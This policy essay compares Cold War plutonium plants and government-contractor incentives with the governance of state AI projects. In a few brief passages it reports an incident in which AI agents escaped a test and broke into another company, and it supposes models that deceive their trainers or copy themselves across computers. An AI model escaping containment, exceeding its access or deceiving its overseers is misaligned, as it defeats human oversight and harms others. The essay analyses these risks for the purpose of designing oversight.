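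Soviet nuclear inspectors had access to secrets but no independence. Until 1984, their committee was a division of the weapons ministry. In 1975 it approved the safety report for Chernobyl's second pair of reactors, although the report left out a required list of the ways the design broke safety regulations. For an inspector with a security clearance to be independent, someone outside the project must appoint and pay them, and they must be able to stop the work or report to someone who can.

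Clearing more people to read a project's hazard reports makes it more likely that someone will spot a fatal flaw, but also that someone will leak the reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reader has a 2% chance of spotting the flaw and a 0.1% chance of leaking. If n readers act independently, the chance that at least one spots the flaw is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, and the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

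| Readers | Chance of spotting the flaw | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 18% |
| 400 | Over 99% | 33% |

Increasing the number of readers from 20 to 100 adds 54 percentage points to the chance of catching the flaw and 8 to the chance of a leak. Increasing it from 200 to 400 adds about 2 points to the chance of catching the flaw and 15 to the chance of a leak. Restricting the report to very few readers therefore gives up a lot of safety for a little security, especially since a leaked hazard report usually does less harm than stolen weights. But the formula applies only if readers think independently. If they all believe that the dangerous conditions will never occur, as many RBMK engineers apparently did, adding readers will help much less.

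A closed incident database would let cleared developers and regulators share accident reports without making them public. Chernobyl's engineers could have used one to learn what happened at Leningrad, if the weapons ministry had reported it honestly. It would have helped less with the control rods, since every RBMK plant had already received a warning about them. The database would work better if each entry explained the reason for any new rule and named someone who had to act on it.

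Stix and colleagues propose something similar for companies. Before using a highly advanced model internally, a company would document its capabilities, tests and safeguards, and share the document with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Two new bodies inside the company would oversee its use. The agencies would be more independent of the company than these bodies, but much less independent if their own government were directing the race.

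California exempts AI developers' incident reports from its public records law, but from 2027 its emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary of them every year. A federal project could likewise keep its weights secret, give full accident reports to cleared inspectors who answer to Congress, and publish enough for outsiders to notice when the official explanation does not fit the published facts.

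## What happened in the secret plutonium plants of the Cold War?

In less than a month in the autumn of 1957, three plants that made material for nuclear weapons had serious accidents. Plutonium caught fire at Rocky Flats in Colorado on 11 September. A tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak in the Soviet Urals on 29 September, and on 10 October workers at Windscale in north-west England found their reactor on fire. Each plant worked in secret and belonged to a government that wanted more bombs quickly, so the three are a close precedent for a secret state AI project.

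The records of the secret plutonium plants show what managers did once they knew about a hazard. But the plants can't show how often state projects fail, since historians study them because they failed.

### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, about 15 miles from Denver, opened in 1952 to make pits, the plutonium cores that set off nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned it, and Dow Chemical and later Rockwell International ran it. From the mid-1960s it was the only American plant making pits in quantity, so closing it for safety work would have stopped the supply of new warheads.

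Small pieces of plutonium can catch fire on their own in air, so workers handled the metal through rubber gloves sealed into cabinets called glove boxes. In 1957 residues ignited in one of these boxes. The fire spread through the ducts and destroyed many of the filters that kept plutonium from escaping outdoors, according to ATSDR's *Rocky Flats Environmental Technology Site* (2005), a federal assessment of the risk to residents. On 11 May 1969 residues ignited in another box, and the fire spread through several hundred boxes in two buildings. Although managers had known for 12 years what such a fire could do, they had fitted combustible shielding, which protected workers from radiation but fed the fire.

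The 1969 fire damaged filters but did not break through the roof. Len Ackland, a journalism professor who wrote a history of the plant, says in High Country News' *A new major study looks at the public-health effects* that the fire almost did, and that the result would have been a disaster like Chernobyl. A hole in the roof would have let out much more plutonium than the damaged filters did, though Ackland's comparison is not an estimate of the amount.

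The drums are a clearer example of managers tolerating a known hazard. From 1958 the plant stored more than 5,000 drums of waste outdoors, many full of oil contaminated with plutonium. By 1964 staff had identified leaks from the drums as a major problem, but the plant did not pave the area until 1969. *Evaluation of Historical Environmental Data* explains that removing the drums disturbed the soil and let the wind carry more of it away. ATSDR reports that six windy days in 1968 and 1969 account for more than 90% of the plutonium that blew off the site. The plant could probably have prevented most of this release by covering the soil as soon as it moved the drums.

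Nobody knows exactly how much plutonium the wind carried from the drum area beyond the plant's land. *Plutonium release from the 903 pad at Rocky Flats* gives a best estimate of 7 curies (a unit of radioactivity; one curie of weapons plutonium weighs roughly 15 grams). Dow's own estimate was 6.1 curies, while RAC's *Estimated Exposure and Lifetime Cancer Incidence Risk from 903 Area Plutonium Releases* (1999) gives an upper bound of 58.

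Estimates of the plutonium released in the 1957 fire vary even more. *Plutonium releases from the 1957 fire at Rocky Flats* puts the upper bound at about 0.05 curies, but this figure is uncertain by a factor of about 100, and other estimates run into the tens of curies. Good monitoring data do not exist for the years of the highest releases, so investigators working for the state of Colorado had to reconstruct the fire from events inside the building, as Radiological Assessments Corporation's *What Can Environmental Data Tell Us About Past Releases from Rocky Flats?* describes.

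Despite these releases, ATSDR concluded that residents' exposures had stayed below harmful levels. It relied mainly on Colorado's ten-year study, which a panel of 12 outside experts oversaw, and acknowledged that the underlying models were uncertain. KUNC's *Here's What You Should Know About Radiation at Rocky Flats* (2019) summarises studies of the plant's workers, which found fewer deaths than expected from all causes, all cancers and lung cancer. These studies did not rule out a risk, because people with jobs are generally healthier than the wider population, and comparing the two can hide a moderate excess of cancer.

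Local people learned that plutonium had left the Rocky Flats site only after the 1969 fire, when two independent scientists, Edward Martell and Stuart Poet, found it in the surrounding environment. Before then, most people in the Denver area knew little about the plant, according to *Public Awareness and Resistance to Rocky Flats*, by the campaign group Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship.

Twenty years later, in June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant as part of a criminal investigation. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals, and some members of the grand jury publicly objected. Neighbours sued Dow and Rockwell in 1990 over damage to their property. They won a jury verdict in 2006, lost it on appeal and settled in 2016 for $375 million, which the companies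 could reclaim from the government under their indemnities.

### Mayak

The Soviet Union's Mayak plant began making plutonium in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. Extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves an intensely radioactive liquid, and the plant did not have enough tanks to hold it. From 1949 to 1956 its managers discharged about 76 million cubic metres of liquid waste into the small Techa river. The waste contained roughly 2.75 million curies of radioactivity, most of it released in 1950 and 1951. Nobody told the villagers downstream what was in the water they drank.

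When officials surveyed the river in 1951, they found heavy contamination. They redirected the worst of the waste into Lake Karachay, which has no outlet, and over the following decade moved about 7,500 people away from the river. The lake shrank in the dry spring of 1967, and wind blew about 600 curies of radioactive dust from its exposed bed over the surrounding area.

The 1957 explosion happened after the cooling failed in an underground tank of waste and the waste heated up and dried out. About 2 million of the tank's 20 million curies of radioactivity drifted away from the site. Officials evacuated more than 10,000 people, most of them only months later. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, described the disaster in 1976. By then the US Central Intelligence Agency had known about it for years without telling the American public. The Soviet government admitted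 it in 1989.

Mayak's own workers received some of the highest doses. The gray is a unit for the radiation energy a body absorbs, and a sudden dose of about 4 grays kills roughly half of people who go untreated. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* reports that the average worker received around 0.2 grays or more each year until 1953, and some accumulated as much as 10 grays over a longer period. Plutonium intake was highest from 1949 to 1958, when workers had no respirators.

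*Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers* (Sokolnikov, Preston and colleagues, 2015) followed 25,757 Mayak workers until 2008 and counted 1,825 deaths from solid cancers other than lung, liver and bone cancer, the three most closely linked to plutonium. *Beyond Two-Stage Models for Lung Carcinogenesis in the Mayak Workers* reports 895 deaths from lung cancer in the same group. Many of these people would have died of cancer anyway, and many smoked. But workers with higher doses had more cancers, particularly in the organs where plutonium collects, as *The effects of chronic diseases on plutonium urinary excretion in former workers* notes.

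Radiation also harmed people along the Techa. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* describes research that attributes 40% of 50 recorded leukaemia deaths, or about 20, to radiation. If 10,000 people each received 1 gray, the estimated excess would be 8 or 9 cases over ten years (0.85 per 10,000 person-years per gray), with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 15 cases. Ostroumova, Preston and colleagues (2008), in *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*, studied almost 10,000 women who had lived by the river and found that breast cancer also increased with dose.

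### Windscale

Britain built two reactors at Windscale to make plutonium for its own bombs. In 1957 Harold Macmillan's government was hurrying to develop a hydrogen bomb, partly to persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again. Engineers loaded the reactors with cartridges that the designers had not planned for, to produce more of the materials for the bomb.

The reactors' graphite stored energy as neutrons struck it, and could release that energy suddenly as heat. Windscale's staff had known this since 1952 and periodically heated the graphite to release the energy in a controlled way, but they had no full operating manual for the procedure, and their thermometers were not in the hottest places. During one of these operations in October 1957, they thought the reaction was dying away and heated the core again, and it caught fire. They eventually put the fire out with water, which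 they feared might cause an explosion.

The fire released about 1,800 terabecquerels (49,000 curies) of iodine-131, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid, and children receive it mainly through milk. Officials began testing milk immediately and had farmers destroy about a month's production from 200 square miles. Some children still received thyroid doses above 0.1 grays, but *Airborne Radioiodine* reports that studies up to 2020 found no statistically significant increase in thyroid cancer among the most exposed groups. Projections based on estimated doses range from a few dozen to more than 100 deaths across the whole population. These findings are compatible because so few extra deaths could not be detected among the many people who die of cancer anyway.

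The public knew about the fire and the milk within days but did not learn the causes. William Penney, who had led the development of the British bomb, finished an inquiry on 26 October that found serious faults in the plant's instruments and organisation. Macmillan withheld Penney's report because he feared it would damage the nuclear negotiations with Washington. The government published a shorter account that put more of the blame on errors of judgement by the staff. The full report came out in 1988.

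### Companies that hid the danger

Companies have also concealed deadly hazards without an arms race or secrecy laws. In 1935 the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, an American asbestos company, agreed by letter with a lawyer for its competitor Johns-Manville that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better for them. Their companies then helped pay for research on the dust, on condition that they could decide what to publish. These rivals cooperated to hide a fault they shared, whereas Hadshar and Davidson hope that rival AI companies will expose one another's faults. Lawyers for sick workers obtained the letters in 1977. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos exposure at work, many more than any credible estimate of deaths from the three plutonium plants combined.

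In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about 40 tonnes of toxic gas. Estimates of the death toll range from about 3,800 to more than 16,000. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, although Indian state institutions also held shares. Engineers from the parent company had warned of a possible toxic release in 1982. By 1984 the plant was losing money, and its managers had switched off the refrigeration meant to keep the chemical cool. Saving money made the plant less safe, as the hurry to make plutonium had done at the weapons plants.

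| What people concealed | Year it began | Year the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium beyond the Rocky Flats boundary | 1957 | 1969–70 | About 12 years |
| Waste in the Techa river | 1949 | About 1990 | About 40 years |
| The Mayak tank explosion | 1957 | 1976 abroad, 1989 officially | 19 and 32 years |
| Penney's full findings on Windscale | 1957 | 1988 | 30 years |
| The asbestos companies' letters | 1935 | 1977 | 42 years |
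| The 1982 safety warning at Bhopal | 1982 | 1984, after the leak | 2 years |

The asbestos companies kept their secret for as long as the Soviet government did, but ordinary lawsuits eventually exposed it. Soviet villagers could not have obtained Mayak's files by suing. In Britain, the secrecy ended when the official 30-year limit expired.

### How much was due to the race?

The race is probably the best explanation for Mayak's dumping of waste in the Techa. Building enough storage tanks first would have delayed the Soviet bomb, and the worst dumping ended within about two years of the first Soviet test in August 1949. At Windscale, competition increased the demands on the reactors, and Macmillan wanted American help, which gave him a reason to hide Penney's criticisms. The race is a weaker explanation for what happened with the drums at Rocky Flats. The plant could have covered the contaminated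 soil without making fewer pits, so ordinary neglect explains the delay in covering it at least as well.

In Mayak's first decade, managers also did not understand their technology well. *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation* attributes the workers' exposure to flawed processes, poor protective equipment and a lack of knowledge about radiation's effects on the body. A company making plutonium for profit in 1948 would have known just as little, though it might have had less reason to hurry.

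People also tolerated much more radiation then than they do now, but Mayak was bad even by the standards of its time. In the early 1950s the recommended American limit for workers came to roughly 0.15 grays of gamma radiation a year, and the average worker at Mayak received more than that.

Comparing Mayak with Rocky Flats exaggerates the difference between the two governments, because the plants did different jobs. Rocky Flats shaped plutonium that other plants had already made, so it never had Mayak's vast quantities of liquid waste. Hanford, in Washington state, is a fairer comparison because, like Mayak, it had reactors and extracted plutonium from their fuel. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* reports that Mayak's workers received much higher external doses than Hanford's, and on average inhaled much more plutonium than American or British workers in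 similar jobs. Both plants raced to make plutonium for their country's first bombs, and Hanford did so earlier, when scientists knew less, so racing and inexperience can't account for the whole difference in exposure.

Dictatorship probably explains much of the rest. American workers could quit, and the AEC had to worry about Congress, newspapers and lawsuits. But these checks were weak when the public knew nothing. In December 1949 Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 so that the Air Force could learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants, and the public did not find out until 1986.

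The people who ran Rocky Flats could see that the drums were leaking, so secrecy did not cause the leaks. It mainly protected them from outsiders who would have demanded that they act. Unlike the workers at Oak Ridge, who had lacked information they needed to avoid an accident, the managers at Rocky Flats knew about the problem but did not have a strong enough reason to act on it.

### When practice improved

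Rocky Flats became much cleaner while the arms race was still going on. More than 99.9% of the plutonium that the plant released into the air escaped between 1953 and 1969, according to ATSDR. The plant kept making pits for another 20 years, including during the American arms build-up of the 1980s. ATSDR's figures also imply that the highest yearly average concentration outside the site from routine work fell by a factor of 2,000 between 1957 and 1978.

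The timing suggests that outside attention helped. From 1970 Colorado's health department published monthly reports on pollution around the plant. But the managers had also just had a disastrous fire and had finally paved the drum area, so the state's monitoring doesn't explain all of the improvement. It also didn't prevent further accidents. In 1973 the plant processed scrap contaminated with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and some of the tritium reached reservoirs downstream. When federal agents arrived in 1989, regulators still found violations of the waste laws.

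It is harder to tell what the end of the arms race contributed. Rocky Flats stopped production in 1989, which reduced its emissions again. The raid led to an agreement under which the Department of Energy paid Colorado to oversee health and environmental studies at the plant. Most of the reliable knowledge about the plant's earlier releases comes from those studies.

Mayak improved with much less outside pressure. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* reports that average doses in the last 20 years it covers did not exceed 0.005 grays a year, a fortieth of the early level. Mayak's managers had a practical reason to protect skilled workers, who were hard to replace, but less reason to protect the Techa River. The plant discharged more liquid waste into the river between 2001 and 2004, long after the Cold War. A Russian court found the plant's director responsible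 in 2006 but spared him under an amnesty.

Britain never restarted either of the Windscale reactors after the serious accident there. In 1959 Parliament required commercial reactors to have licences and created an inspectorate to enforce them, but it exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale. The law therefore first applied to companies, none of which had yet had a serious accident.

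A racing state may examine a risk more carefully when it threatens everyone. In 1942, scientists working on the American bomb calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and found that it could not, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*. They did this even though they believed Germany might be ahead of them. But the question took little effort to investigate, and because the answer was reassuring, nobody had to choose between safety and the bomb. At Mayak, by contrast, most of the risk from the river fell on villagers who had no say in the project.

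### The limits of the nuclear comparison

Gibbons objects to several comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, including one about "surety", the American military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. A nuclear state guards its weapons and tries to prevent unauthorized use, whereas AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. She argues that AI is also technically harder to control because, unlike a bomb, it can try to escape. Her example is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the company Hugging Face.

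She also compares chief executives with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him and officers can refuse an illegal order, whereas company leaders answer mainly to investors. She concludes that everyone involved in AI needs binding oversight and that governments need more time to prepare.

Gibbons's contrast is fair for finished weapons, but the plutonium plants show that a state can guard its bombs carefully and still be reckless with the waste from making them. The military had to keep warheads from thieves and prevent accidental explosions, or it could lose a war or a city, whereas leaking waste drums threatened neither. By analogy, a state AI project might protect its models from theft much better than companies do, yet run dangerous experiments inside the laboratory. Restricting access would reduce misuse by outsiders,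 the danger she emphasises most, but it would not stop a model from deceiving the people training it.

Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* points out that state control made nuclear technology easier to regulate than AI is today but did not prevent accidents. The historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects more broadly to such comparisons in *Against historic normalization*. He warns that people who are uncertain about the present tend to choose historical analogies with reassuring endings, such as an arms race that the world survived.

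Managers at Rocky Flats and Mayak made improvements partly by learning from their own accidents, which was possible because each accident had physical limits. ATSDR found that plutonium in the soil fell to background levels within two or three miles of the eastern boundary of Rocky Flats. Even the cloud from the Mayak explosion settled over a limited area, which officials could map and evacuate. A frontier model that copied itself onto computers around the world would have no such boundary, so its developers might not get the decades that the plutonium plants had to improve.

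## What happens when companies run a state programme under indemnity?

Dow and Rockwell's contracts let them pass the cost of settling with Rocky Flats' neighbours on to the government. Companies have run most American nuclear weapons plants on similar terms since the Manhattan Project. A national AI project might use such terms too, since Aschenbrenner and Belfield both expect companies to do much of the work. A company's incentives would then come from its contract instead of a market, so its safety discipline would depend heavily on what the contract rewarded.

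### How a GOCO contract works

At a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plant, the state owns the site and decides what the plant makes and how much. A company hires the staff and runs the plant from day to day. The state repays the company's allowable costs and adds a fee, which is the company's profit. Under a cost-plus-award-fee contract, the two sides fix part of the fee in advance, and officials set the rest by scoring the company's work. At nuclear plants, the state also gives the company an indemnity, a promise to pay claims made against the company.

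GAO (1989) traced these terms to the Second World War. The Department of Energy told GAO that even the largest corporations would not have helped build the atomic bomb without both the needs of the war and protection from financial liability.

Shavell's uninsured firm weighs the cost of precautions against the damages it might owe, but a GOCO contractor pays for neither. If it asks for better filters and officials agree, the government buys them, and if plutonium escapes, the government compensates the victims. The company therefore has little reason to skimp on equipment, as the managers at Bhopal did, but also little to fear from an accident. Apart from its reputation and the threat of prosecution, its main concern is its fee.

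Suppose safety carries a share w of the total score, and output, cost and everything else carry the remaining 1 − w. A change that adds a points to the safety score and takes b points off the rest raises the fee only if

wa > (1 − w)b.

If w is 25%, the company must gain more than three safety points for every point it loses elsewhere. If w is 51%, it needs just under one. Officials who choose w therefore also choose how much production the company should give up for safety.

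### Three ways to protect a contractor

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers nuclear accidents. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) describes how it works for the department's contractors. The government pays all public claims from each accident in the United States, up to a limit that was about $13.7 billion in 2018 and rises with inflation. It pays for anyone who is liable, including suppliers and people outside the contract, even if they caused the accident through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Above the limit, the Act commits Congress to do whatever it thinks necessary to compensate the public. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065.

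Owners of commercial reactors get less help than the weapons contractors. They must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country contributes. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the maximum contribution at $24.7 million a year for each of 95 reactors, or about $2.3 billion a year in total. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to worry about its competitors' safety, which the weapons contractors do not have.

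The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), which represents the department's contractors, argues that without the indemnity, a large accident could bankrupt a company and leave victims unpaid, and companies would decline the work. The group is right about victims. The indemnity solves their side of Shavell's judgment-proof problem by ensuring that somebody can pay them, but it doesn't restore the company's incentive to be careful.

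Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorise defence agencies to indemnify contractors, including those doing non-nuclear work, against risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous". The agency must approve the indemnity for each contract, and there is no fixed dollar limit. According to 2002 testimony to the U.S. Senate, procurement rules limit a defence contractor's indemnity in cases of wilful misconduct, but the Department of Energy's indemnity had no evident limit of that kind. An agency could use this law for a frontier AI project, without new legislation, by listing loss of control of a model as a hazard in the contract.

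The third protection is a defence in court. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter sued its manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about but the government did not. The Court reasoned that the choice of design was a discretionary government decision, like the Atomic Energy Commission's protected decisions in the fallout cases.

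An AI developer might struggle to meet the first condition, because a frontier model learns its behaviour in training and nobody writes precise specifications for most of it. The defence would fit better if the Pentagon had ordered the company to remove a particular safeguard and the removal caused the harm. The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so it gives a developer a reason to disclose those but not to look for others.

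### What Rockwell earned at Rocky Flats

Twice a year, officials at the Department of Energy's Albuquerque office scored Rockwell in several areas, gave each area a weight and converted the total into a fee. Environment, safety and health together carried between 20% and 30% of the weight in the fiscal years 1987 and 1988, according to GAO's *Information on Award Fees Paid at Selected DOE Facilities* (1989). These were Rockwell's scores out of 100:

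| Period | Overall | Safety and health | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1986 to March 1987 | 91.3 | 87 | 94 |
| April to September 1987 | 92.1 | 87 | 87 |
| October 1987 to March 1988 | 90.8 | 80 | 94 |
| April to September 1988 | 91.3 | 81 | Scored with safety |

The safety score fell by seven points in the third period, but the overall score barely changed. Safety made up 25% of the overall score, so the fall lowered it by less than two points. The environmental score of 94 counted as "excellent" and covered a period that ended about 14 months before federal agents raided the plant.

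The officials who gave that score worked for a department that was itself resisting environmental law. The report of the Federal District Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), which investigated the plant, lists the department's claims that the hazardous-waste law did not apply to Rocky Flats at all (1983), to waste that was also radioactive (1984), or to certain residues (1987). A judge rejected the last claim in 1990. The grand jury's accusations never went to trial, but the department took these positions openly, so it had little basis for marking Rockwell down for breaking rules that it said did not apply.

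Rockwell received $8.7 million in award fees for 1987 and $10 million for 1988. Over the three years from 1986 it received $26.8 million, about 84% of what was available, according to the abstract of GAO's *DOE'S award fees at Rocky Flats do not adequately reflect ES and H problems*. GAO auditors told Congress in *DOE's Award Fees at Rocky Flats Do Not Adequately Reflect Environmental, Safety, and Health Problems* (1989) that the Department of Energy had played down safety problems and put more emphasis on production, and that its headquarters had not reviewed the scores.

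The raid changed the scoring at once. According to Lettow (2007) in *The Boeing Company v. The United States*, six days before the raid the Albuquerque manager settled on a fee of $5.2 million for running the plant in the first half of 1989. Headquarters refused to agree, sent new people to the site and eventually cut the fee to $2.7 million. It also cut the proposed fee for the second half from $3.1 million to $1.2 million. Including a separate plutonium-recovery project, Rockwell received about $4.5 million for the year, or 29% of the maximum.

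Rockwell sued, and Boeing, which later took over the claim, won back the higher fees. Crowell & Moring's *Award Fee Determination Must Be Made By Designated Official* (2007) explains that the contract named the official who would set the fee, so his superiors could not overrule him without breaching it. The government had argued that this official, the Albuquerque manager, could not set the fee because he was a subject of the criminal investigation, and a generous award might look like a reward for Rockwell's silence. Prosecutors never charged him, but an official who supervises a plant for years will often share the blame for its failures, which gives him a reason not to record them.

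Rockwell's $18.5 million criminal fine almost exactly equalled its fees for 1987 and 1988. In a separate case, a jury found that Rockwell had made false claims for payment in three of ten periods, and the judge tripled the damages to about $4.2 million. The government also had to repay what Rockwell spent defending itself in the original criminal investigation, which ended without charges. Rockwell's later guilty plea concerned different violations.

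Even so, the fine was probably larger than Rockwell's gain from breaking the law, since it would have earned much of its fee anyway. Whether such a fine deters a company depends on how likely the company is to be caught. If ignoring the rules had added $2 million a year to the fee (an invented figure), Rockwell would have expected to make more by obeying them only if it put the yearly chance of an $18.5 million fine above about 11%.

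### Did making contractors pay help?

Until the late 1980s, the Department of Energy also paid its contractors' fines. GAO found that between April 1983 and March 1989 the department paid $295,000 to settle two hazardous-waste cases against them and $528,639 for their lawyers. The department would refuse to pay only if a contractor's top management had done something worse than gross negligence, such as fraud. The Defense Department, which also owned plants that companies ran, made its contractors pay $888,000 themselves over the same period.

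GAO concluded that the Energy Department's policy reduced contractors' incentive to obey the law, but its own figures give little support for this. Inspectors found serious violations in 35% of visits to the Energy Department's plants and 33% of visits to the Defense Department's. The comparison is rough because the plants did different work, but penalties this small and rare may not have influenced behaviour much at either department's plants.

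The award fee could have more effect when officials used it. GAO reviewed eight fee decisions for contractors that had repeatedly broken the waste law. In six, the contractor still received most of the available money. One earned an "excellent" environmental rating because officials weighed 20 accomplishments, such as help with a waste plan, against five weaknesses. In the other two, the Energy Department withheld the entire award, mainly because of poor environmental management.

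### The reforms after 1988

The U.S. Congress's *Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988* required the Energy Department to include the indemnity in every contract with a nuclear risk, and let it fine the indemnified contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), contractors' directors and employees can face criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations, although a nonprofit contractor's fines cannot exceed its fee. Under this design, victims keep their guaranteed compensation and companies regain some reason to be careful. However, the department decides whether to impose a fine, and it also wants the plant's output.

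In June 1989 the energy secretary, James Watkins, announced that environment, safety and health would make up at least 51% of the award fee. Headquarters also began to approve each award, according to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1989). A law now codified as *Prohibition and report on bonuses to contractors operating defense nuclear facilities* bars bonuses at these plants unless officials have considered the contractor's compliance with safety rules.

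Officials still marked generously under the new weights. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1992) found that they judged EG&G, Rockwell's replacement at Rocky Flats, marginal on environment, safety and health, yet rated it "good" overall and paid it a first award of $1.7 million. At an energy research centre that Rockwell still ran in California, officials gave safety and environment 55% of the weight and criticised the company, but paid it about 69% of the available award, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. The problem went beyond nuclear plants. GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009) cites earlier findings that agencies had paid billions of dollars in award fees regardless of how the work turned out.

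The department later made at least one severe cut to a contractor's fee. In February 2014 a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong absorbent burst in an underground store in New Mexico, contaminating workers and closing the site for almost three years. The department had not caught the mistake in advance through its scoring system, but it cut the laboratory contractor's fee for the year by about 90%.

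In 1988 Congress added an inspector from outside the Energy Department, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Board can investigate the weapons plants and publish recommendations, and the energy secretary must accept or reject each one in public. It cannot fine anyone or order a plant to stop, and it depends on the department for access. In 2018 the department restricted what its contractors could tell the Board and which plants the Board could oversee, and Congress had to reaffirm the Board's right of access the following year. An inspector like this, which Rocky Flats lacked in the 1960s, can expose a hazard that programme managers would rather not discuss, but the managers still decide what to do about it.

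The department can also relax its own rules. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had rewritten internal safety orders for a programme of experimental commercial reactors, cutting hundreds of pages and raising the radiation dose that triggers an accident investigation. It had shared the new orders with the companies involved but not with the public. The administration wanted the first of these reactors running by July 2026. The orders do not cover the weapons plants, and no accident has tested them, but the episode illustrates the danger of letting a sponsor that wants quick results write the rules its contractors must follow.

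### What the AI programmes have disclosed

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 by ordering the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform for AI-assisted science. A month later the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Contractors run almost all of the department's national laboratories, so the mission already depends on GOCO contracts. But the contractors' Price-Anderson cover applies only to nuclear accidents. If an AI system at one of these laboratories helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, the victims could not claim compensation under it.

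The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies look less like Rocky Flats. In 2025 it offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's was a fixed-amount prototype agreement, a type exempt from most federal procurement rules. A company paid a fixed price keeps whatever it saves, so it has the usual commercial reason to spend less on testing. Even the usual procurement rules would not guarantee a safety incentive. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Incentive Contracts* denies an award fee to a contractor whose overall cost, schedule and technical performance is unsatisfactory, but it doesn't list safety separately.

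The Pentagon also wants more control over the models themselves. Shortly after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Grogan (2026) wrote in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding a model's weights can use it without depending on a supplier's policies. Government possession of the weights would bring AI closer to the GOCO pattern, in which the state owns the most important equipment. Grogan also makes the much stronger claim that AI's nature is bringing it under government authority, which is hard to reconcile with companies' continued ownership of the leading models.

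A state that owns shares in a company earns its return from the company's profits, so it has no fee to withhold. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, reports that India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a developer that has used public computing power. He shares the worry that a government would be lenient with a company it partly owned, and adds that a stake could become a hidden bailout. A company that expected the state to rescue it after a disaster would have an informal indemnity, without the fines and inspections that now accompany the nuclear indemnity. Kalash would rule out automatic rescues and liability waivers, keep the shares in a fund separate from any regulator, and have companies place their safety documentation in escrow.

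| Arrangement | Indemnity | Pay linked to safety | Independent inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department weapons plants | Yes, for nuclear accidents | Yes | Yes, but it can only recommend |
| Genesis Mission agreements with AI companies | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Pentagon agreements with AI companies | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Public equity stakes, as Kalash proposes | No liability waiver | No | Existing regulators |

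### Does a hybrid combine the worst of both?

A hybrid programme could combine a company's profit motive with a state's immunity from lawsuits. Rocky Flats partly fits that description, since Rockwell earned more by pleasing its customer, the government, than by obeying the waste law, and the government covered the neighbours' claims.

But the neighbours did get paid. The Department of Energy notes that its contractors may not share its sovereign immunity, so people harmed by a contractor may be able to sue the contractor. The families downwind of the Nevada tests sued the government itself and won nothing in court. Victims can therefore be better off if an indemnified company harmed them than if a state agency did. Congress can remove this advantage, as it did in 1984 when it made the government the only defendant in lawsuits over contractors' part in nuclear weapons tests. The government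 could then use its own immunity to defeat those lawsuits.

A company selling AI to the public profits by spending less and releasing sooner, but a GOCO contractor recovers its costs and profits by doing what the government scores highly. At Rocky Flats, that was mostly production. If the government wanted caution and scored it honestly, the profit motive would make the contractor more careful.

The main argument for hybrids is that a state can pay for precautions no ordinary customer would buy, such as months of tests for a danger that mostly threatens strangers. It can also require access for inspectors in the contract, without waiting for Congress to pass a law, and compensate the company for any delay. In the example of the $20 billion precaution, these payments would remove both of the company's reasons to refuse.

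The state would still have its own reasons to refuse a delay, because the delay would set it back in its race against another state. Its officials could give safety a low weight or mark generously, as officials did for Rockwell. Watkins raised the weight to 51% in 1989, while the Cold War was ending, so his reform is weak evidence of what a government would do at the height of a race.

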